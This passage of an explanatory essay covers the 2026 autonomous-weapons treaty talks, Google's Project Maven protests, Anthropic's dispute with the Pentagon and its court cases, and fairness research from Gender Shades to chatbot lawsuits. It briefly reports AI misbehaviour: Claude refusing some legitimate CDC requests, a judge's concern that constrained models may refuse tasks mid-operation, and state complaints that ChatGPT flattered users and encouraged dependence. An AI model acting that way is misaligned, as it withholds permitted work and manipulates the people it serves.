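The CCW's expert group meanwhile drafted a text, under instructions to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text. Human Rights Watch, which had emailed Russell, used its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) to ask governments to agree at their November conference to negotiate a treaty. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had already questioned whether the CCW was the right place, since 66 UN member states do not belong to it. The institute also argued that present tensions were no excuse, because governments had agreed treaties on nuclear and biological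 weapons at the height of the Cold War.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with two timetables for a binding protocol under discussion. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed finishing the protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

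Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the right of observers such as the European Union to speak. The main argument came on the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies also reported that Russia and the United States had opposed binding rules.

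| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

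Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The expert group has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. It will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

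Russia and the United States both say that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. The legal news service Jurist reports that Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it argued for balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In its working paper of 4 November, which Edwards quotes, the United States argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians. This is the debate about accuracy that Russell regretted, and it still helps the United States because the convention concerns indiscriminate weapons.

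The United States also argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. The argument about speed is less persuasive because the United States proposed spending five more years on its voluntary rules, while the seven countries wanted a draft treaty within one year.

The majority replied that governments wrote the laws of war for people, not for automated targeting. Neither side disputes that those laws apply, but a general duty to spare civilians does not settle how long a weapon may search for targets on its own, or how well its operator must understand it. The majority wanted rules on these questions that governments could not simply drop. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains the opposition less in legal terms,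 saying that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing the weapons.

Estimates of the majority's size vary, partly because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point* counts 98 supporters at the conference, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" such an instrument. The coalition's worldwide count is 130. Even on the lowest estimate, the majority far outnumbers the opponents, whom Stop Killer Robots puts at about a dozen.

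### How the campaigners reacted

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cited both the Swiss foreign ministry's praise for a "significant step forward" and a news report that called the same result a minimal consensus. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

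The Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots both dismissed the result. Tegmark, whose institute is best known for its concern about extinction, called it an "empty agreement" and said governments would go on talking "while these weapons enable atrocities". Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, a humanitarian coalition, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". After more than a decade of campaigning together, the two groups' public language had become hard to tell apart, with the institute speaking of present atrocities and the coalition of a danger to humanity.

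Tegmark's claim goes somewhat beyond the evidence. According to ABC News, activists themselves say that drones that strike targets independently have appeared in only a few instances. NPR reports a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but adds that people still control such drones remotely. A treaty covering only fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented most of those deaths.

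Several campaigners now want to move the negotiations out of the CCW. Russell suggested two ways of doing this in 2022. One was to use the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity and which adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after another consensus-based forum had failed to adopt it. The other was for governments to negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines after six non-governmental organisations built a movement for a ban. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute has urged governments to use every mechanism "within and beyond" the current process.

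The United States, Russia and Israel might well not join such a treaty, and how much their absence matters depends on which concern the treaty is meant to address. People who want the world to declare that machines must not decide to kill would gain something from a treaty that a hundred countries signed. The treaty could also slow the spread of cheap weapons if the countries that make and sell them joined. But it would do little to prevent a clash between the autonomous forces of two nuclear powers that had refused to sign.

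## Refusing military work: Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026

Campaigners for a treaty want governments to limit military AI, and some of the people who build AI have tried to set limits themselves. In 2018 Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that their managers had accepted. In 2026 the managers of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep working for the Pentagon but refused to drop two limits on its use of Claude.

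### Project Maven and Google's promise

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The system used machine learning to find and label objects in the footage, such as vehicles and people. Google supplied software and expertise. People still chose what to attack, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Google described its contribution as non-offensive. But a vehicle the software identified could later become the target of a strike.

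Google's role became public in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company should stay out of the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that Google could not leave moral responsibility for its technology to its customers, and that it would lose the public's trust by doing the work.

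Hundreds of academics supported them in an open letter that May. Lucy Suchman, who had co-directed a chapter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the 1980s, helped write it. The academics thought it was a short step from software that identifies targets to drones that kill without human supervision. They also objected to American drone strikes themselves, and feared that the military might get access to Google's data about its users. Neither letter depended on a fear of human extinction.

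In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles. He listed four things Google would not build: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. The employees had asked for much more. Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and recruitment, for example. The principles might even have allowed Maven, because one could argue that injuring people is not the main purpose of labelling objects in a video.

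In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, Google deleted the list and promised instead to use human oversight and to respect international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development amid growing global competition. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as its first model.

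### Why a few thousand employees could win

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, tried to explain why AI workers had been so successful. Belfield used a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a group has power if it can make failure to agree harmful to the other side and can withstand the harm to itself.

Google's AI staff could do both because they were scarce. Estimates of the number of AI specialists in the world ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. They were hard to replace and could easily find other jobs. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Google was also more vulnerable to bad publicity than Palantir, because Google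 relies on the public to use its services, while Palantir sells data software mostly to governments and large companies.

Belfield also described the Maven dispute as a game with three players, each of whom could block a change. Managers and the government seem to have assumed that only they would decide whether technology companies did military work, but employees turned out to have a veto too. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract.

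Researchers outside companies used similar tactics. In April 2018, fifty said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

Belfield did not expect the employees' advantages to last without effort. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say in public. Universities were training many more specialists, who might not share the outlook of people who had attended the same small conferences for years. Each campaign also dealt with only one project. Two Google employees complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" after staff discovered that the company was also building a censored search engine for China.

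### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic relaxed its usual rules for the Pentagon to allow offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

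In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

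Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a legal category for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

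At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here." The formal letter arrived the same day and was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, interpreted it as covering only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts.

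### Anthropic's grounds for the two limits

Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits, and he based the weapons limit on the state of the technology. He wrote that AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that Anthropic would not supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not match the judgment of trained soldiers, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist.

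He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, thought that fully autonomous ones might also be critical, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. He also did not cite catastrophic risks such as accidental wars, massacres by drone swarms or loss of control, and he used the word "existential" only to describe the importance of defending democracies with AI.

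The surveillance limit did rest on principle. Amodei considered mass surveillance of Americans "incompatible with democratic values" even where it was legal. The government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of the life of everyone in the country. In his emails to the Pentagon, he also made the practical argument that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

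A more capable Claude would therefore strengthen the objection to mass surveillance by making such surveillance easier, but a more reliable Claude would remove the main objection to using it in weapons, leaving only the demand for oversight. Campaigners in Geneva had a similar problem, because their argument that autonomous weapons would hit the wrong people would weaken as the weapons became more accurate.

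Reliability may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would contradict the company's founding purpose. In a long essay that January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a much larger fear than a malfunctioning drone. In the negotiations, though, he presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models behave, an argument the Pentagon could accept without sharing Anthropic's politics.

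Anthropic is well known for worrying about catastrophic risk, but in its dispute with the Pentagon it raised concerns about privacy and about weapons that might kill the wrong people. People in AI ethics had been raising both concerns for years.

### The Pentagon's case

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the day before the deadline that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was about who should decide such matters. Hegseth said they were not for "unelected tech executives", and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

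The democratic argument is serious because voters can replace a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the Pentagon, but the public has no say in a company's usage policy. A commander also needs to know that a system will be available during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) made the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thought a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations.

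Anthropic replied that it was only choosing what to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. If the Pentagon really wanted neither use, it would have given up little by agreeing to both limits. It might reasonably have worried, though, about disputes over what counted as "mass" surveillance or "fully" autonomous weapons, or about other suppliers asking for their own limits.

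The law is also a weaker limit than the Pentagon implied. The purchase of personal data that worried Amodei is already legal. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Parnell described what officials wanted in February 2026, but his assurance did not bind their successors.

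The disputed limits would have been hard to enforce. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order in San Francisco, found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had installed it. This makes Hegseth's talk of a veto hard to accept, but it also means the limits would have protected people only if the Pentagon honored them.

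### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company went to two courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Lin issued a first ruling in Anthropic's favour |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the designation under the second law |
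| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin struck down the designation under the first law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | The judges upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They argued instead that the government had lost trust in the company, partly because of what it had told the press. Lin found that claim hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to force the company to supply Claude, or with the government's later work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. She accepted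 that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more deference. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the judges wrote that the designation had arisen from the company's refusal. They did not claim that the Pentagon had found a fault in Claude.

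In September the majority held that this refusal was a reasonable basis for the designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail. Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch does not fully address this concern, because a model can refuse a task by itself. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon, however, used a different version and could test each model before installing it.

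At the hearing in May, Katsas had also worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But the models that would replace Claude are equally unpredictable, so unpredictability doesn't justify the Pentagon excluding only Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

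The Pentagon stopped using Claude in early October. The military had used it until then, including in operations against Iran, and a former official expected its removal to be painful, according to BBC reports cited by 吳 (2026) in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. In September, Vincent (2026) had reported on the plan to move classified work off Anthropic's models in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that the change had not disrupted operations, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Palantir is a military contractor, so Sankar had an interest in saying so. Palantir's Maven platform, which had included Claude, grew out of the project that Google's employees had protested against.

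Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Anthropic argues that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned similar rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

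### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits, but its contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The part of the contract that OpenAI published barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Critics objected that this mostly repeated existing rules, some of which the Pentagon could change. After several days of criticism, OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had rushed the announcement.

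OpenAI also relied on technical protections. It would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keep its staff involved. In theory this gives a company more control than a contract alone, and more than Anthropic had. In a memo to his staff that leaked in March, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company, and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

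Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses before Anthropic's deadline, and Google reportedly did so for classified work in April. Google's contract reportedly states that the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. By June the Pentagon was testing models from all three companies as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

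### Whether AI workers still have a veto

Hundreds of Google employees, and a smaller number at OpenAI, sided with Anthropic in February by signing an open letter that asked their managers to keep the same two limits. In March employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic "in their personal capacities", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement. In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly signed a deal to do it anyway.

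Belfield had foreseen some of the reasons for the weaker result. He thought people who favoured working with the military might become the more united group, and that the terms of the debate would become harder to change over time. Google had also become more willing to confront its staff. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

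The larger change was in how much a refusal could cost. In 2018 Google gave up a contract that was tiny by its standards, and the government did not retaliate. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. If managers expect a similar penalty, they may think it cheaper to lose some valued employees than to meet their demands, even if those employees are as hard to replace as ever.

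Belfield's idea of a three-player veto also needs qualifying, because employees could stop Google from working on Maven, but the project continued with other contractors. Anthropic's managers and the employees who agreed with them were in the same position, because the Pentagon could turn to three other suppliers. The Pentagon depended on Claude enough to need about seven months to remove it, but this only delayed the change.

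The February letter was an attempt to address this problem, since people at competing companies were asking for the same limits. If staff at every major supplier had held to those limits, the Pentagon would have had no other source of a comparable model. But xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

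## How the study of everyday harms became a field of its own

In February 2018, a month before Google's part in Project Maven became public, researchers met at New York University for the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. They studied software that companies and governments already used to rank job applicants, advise judges and analyse faces. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) presented *Gender Shades* there, and it became the field's best-known audit.

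### An audit of three companies' software

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that labels a photographed face male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each sold such software to other businesses. None of them said what photographs they had trained it on or published its accuracy on standard tests. Outsiders could check it only by submitting photographs they had already labeled and counting the mistakes.

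Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to this purpose. In two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so software could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get a high score. They built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each category covers many shades.

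They ran the test in April and May 2017. These are the shares of each group that the software mislabelled:

| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but at least 61% of each company's mistakes. A customer who saw only the last column could miss this and think the software worked well enough for everyone. Skin colour alone does not explain the disparity, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training photographs.

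The paper defines its error rate as the share of the software's labels that were wrong, but its figures are consistent only if the rate is the share of people in each group whom the software mislabelled. IBM's 34.7%, for example, would then mean about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women. Those 94 make up 61% of IBM's roughly 154 mistakes, which matches the proportion the paper gives.

Photo quality could also have caused the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were good and the members' skin types varied most. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only 91 of the South Africans had lighter skin, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but poor photographs can't be the main cause.

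The audit tested whether software could tell women from men, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. People often cite the audit as proof that police face recognition is biased. Buolamwini and Gebru cited separate research for that claim and left later researchers to find out whether the gaps they had measured also appeared in identification.

### What the companies changed

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though IBM still mislabelled about one in six. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%.

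This comparison suggests that public embarrassment worked, but it was not a controlled experiment, because nobody chose at random which companies to name. A company that knows the test can also improve its score more than its product. Amazon disputed the result, arguing in part that its police customers used a different feature. More than 70 researchers publicly defended the audit, including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who later became a prominent voice on extinction risk.

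In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police forces. The audits had given critics evidence, but the protests probably explain the timing. The decisions also went further than an accuracy test could justify. Software that recognises everyone equally well would pass an audit and also be more useful for surveillance, so people who objected to police surveillance itself needed a different argument, as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had found in the 1980s.

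### Crawford's complaint and two new conferences

Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research, had argued for such work in The New York Times in June 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, she complained that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called these warnings a distraction from discrimination that was already happening. Her examples included photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and online advertising that showed highly paid jobs to women less often than to men. She noted that the people speaking loudest about superintelligence were affluent white men, who perhaps faced no more pressing threat.

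We can learn little about whether a fear is justified from who holds it, but who holds it may well influence which research gets funded. None of the project titles in the Future of Life Institute's first 37 grants, announced the year before, mentioned discrimination, which supports Crawford's point about funding. But the grants don't show that discrimination research lost funding, because Elon Musk gave his money specifically for AI safety.

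That October, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a remedy in their Nature article *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*. They wanted researchers to study how a system affects everyone it touches, from its design to its use and regulation. For a hiring tool, that would mean asking who decided to buy it and what happens to the people it rejects, as well as how often it makes mistakes.

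Fairness researchers had held workshops alongside a large machine learning conference since 2014. The New York meeting gave them their own conference, now called FAccT. In the same month AAAI, the society behind the 2009 panel, helped start a second conference in New Orleans, on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES). AIES was broader from the start. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh presented a paper there on the dangers of an AI arms race, and a year later the conference accepted Raji and Buolamwini's audit. The study of everyday harms therefore became its own field, but at least one of its conferences also included people who feared catastrophe.

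The new field took methods from several older ones. Lawyers contributed the idea of disparate impact from American employment law. Under this idea, a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. Sociologists studied how officials actually use a score, and journalists did some of the earliest audits.

A dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, shows why the field needed all of them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black people as higher risk but only 23% of white people. The company that made it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both could be true, as this invented example shows:

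| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People whom police arrest again | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people whom police arrest again | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Flagged people who stay out of trouble | 10 | 4 |
| Share of all who stay out of trouble that the program flags | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

In both groups, police later arrest 80% of the people the program flags, so a flag means the same in each. The program also flags 80% of the people in each group who are later arrested. Yet among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to have been flagged as those in the other group. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when the groups' rates of rearrest differ, unless prediction is perfect.

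The proof doesn't establish which kind of fairness a court should prefer. That depends on what the score is for and on how bad it is to jail someone who would have done no harm. The rearrest figures may also reflect where police patrol, and mathematics on the same data can't reveal whether they do.

### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

By 2020 technology companies were competing to build ever larger language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Gebru had moved to Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on AI ethics. They wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with two linguists at the University of Washington, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and it appeared at FAccT in March 2021. In it they review existing research to consider whether language models can be too big.

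One argument concerned the energy used to train models. The paper cited an estimate that training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues thought it unfair that people in places such as the Maldives and Sudan would suffer from the resulting climate change when the models mostly served speakers of English. Google engineers later calculated that the estimate for the search was 88 times too high, which would make the true figure about three tonnes. That weakens the example, but the question of who is harmed and who benefits applies to any large use of energy.

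The argument about training data has held up better. Text from the web overrepresents some people, no matter how much a company collects. OpenAI chose pages for one early model from links shared on Reddit, a discussion site whose American users were mostly young men. Some developers also deleted every page that contained a word on a list of obscenities, which removed writing by gay and transgender people who use some of those words about themselves. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they have the budget to document, because they can't correct for a collection's biases without knowing what it contains.

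The title comes from their description of a language model as a program that stitches words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply the meaning, because they are used to fluent language coming from someone who means something by it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into a call for violence. The translation had no clumsy wording that might have made the officers suspicious.

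Language models have since become far more capable than the image of a parrot suggests, but the warning about trust can still apply to capable models. A chatbot that is usually right may be more dangerous when it is wrong, because its users have stopped checking its answers.

### Gebru's departure from Google

Google's managers saw the paper in autumn 2020 and told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google would not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed a group of colleagues to say that their efforts on diversity were achieving nothing. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected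 of a manager.

Gebru says Google fired her and that she had offered to discuss leaving but had not resigned. Jeff Dean, who headed Google's AI research, told staff that she had set an ultimatum and that Google had respected her decision to leave. He said that her team had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

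The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events, including the conditions, but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation and why Google objected to the paper. Dean's criticism of the energy figures was partly right, as the later calculation showed. But conferences have their own reviewers to deal with missing references, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for the quality of their literature reviews.

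Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 other people signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he did not say that Google had dismissed Gebru. That December Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked some researchers to strike a positive tone. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell for copying confidential files. She had reportedly searched them for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

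The dispute also affected researchers outside Google. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference, and at least one academic turned down a Google grant. Because a company controls access to its models and can stop its employees from publishing, outsiders could no longer be sure that its published research on harms included the worst findings. A year later, Gebru founded an independent institute with money from charitable foundations. Researchers there could publish without a company's approval, but they gave up the inside access that had made company jobs attractive. Gebru and her three coauthors kept working together, and in 2023 they published a joint response to a letter calling for a pause in AI development.

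### Suits over chatbots

The warning about trust became more urgent once people began confiding in chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several of these cases in January 2026, so no jury decided in those cases whether the chatbot had contributed to the deaths.

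According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), Kentucky brought the first state suit of this kind the same month, also against Character.AI. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy partly to "potential litigation related liabilities", but also to high costs and dealings with regulators.

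Two days later the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main charge is that the company told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages delusions, and assists or fails to discourage violence and suicide. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of making ChatGPT flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them dependent on it. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the lawsuits are not the result of eight independent investigations.

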